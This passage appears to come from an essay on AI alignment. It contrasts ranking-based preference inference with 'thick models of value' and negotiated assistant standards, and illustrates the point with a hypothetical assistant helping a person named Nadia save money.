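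In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is representing what people want as a ranking of options. A ranking based on behaviour mixes values with addiction, impulse and social pressure. One can try to remove these influences by counting only fully informed choices, or by excluding choices made under the wrong conditions, but the ranking doesn't show what counts as full information or which conditions are wrong, so someone has to decide. They propose "thick models of value", which would also represent the reasons behind people's choices and the connections between their values. Such a model might record that Nadia wants savings to be independent in old age, and a system could use this to judge whether a purchase conflicts with what she cares about. This seems more promising than inferring a single number for how much she likes saving, but Edelman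 and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. They suggest that a general AI assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Their proposal resembles the inverse modeller's reply to Baron, because the standard comes from outside the behaviour. Inference would still be useful for finding out what a particular person believes and needs.

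An assistant that followed such standards could help Nadia without first deciding which explanation was right. It could explain compound interest and offer an automatic transfer. If she simply preferred to spend, she would decline and lose nothing. But Kőszegi and Rabin warn that a policy designed to help people who make one kind of mistake without harming rational people may hurt people who make a different kind. If Nadia underestimates how much she will need the money, she may accept the transfer and regret it. Letting her cancel at any time would protect her from this, but would also let her cancel on payday whenever she was tempted to spend. Requiring a week's notice might be a sensible compromise, but whoever sets the notice period has to decide how far to trust what she wants on payday.
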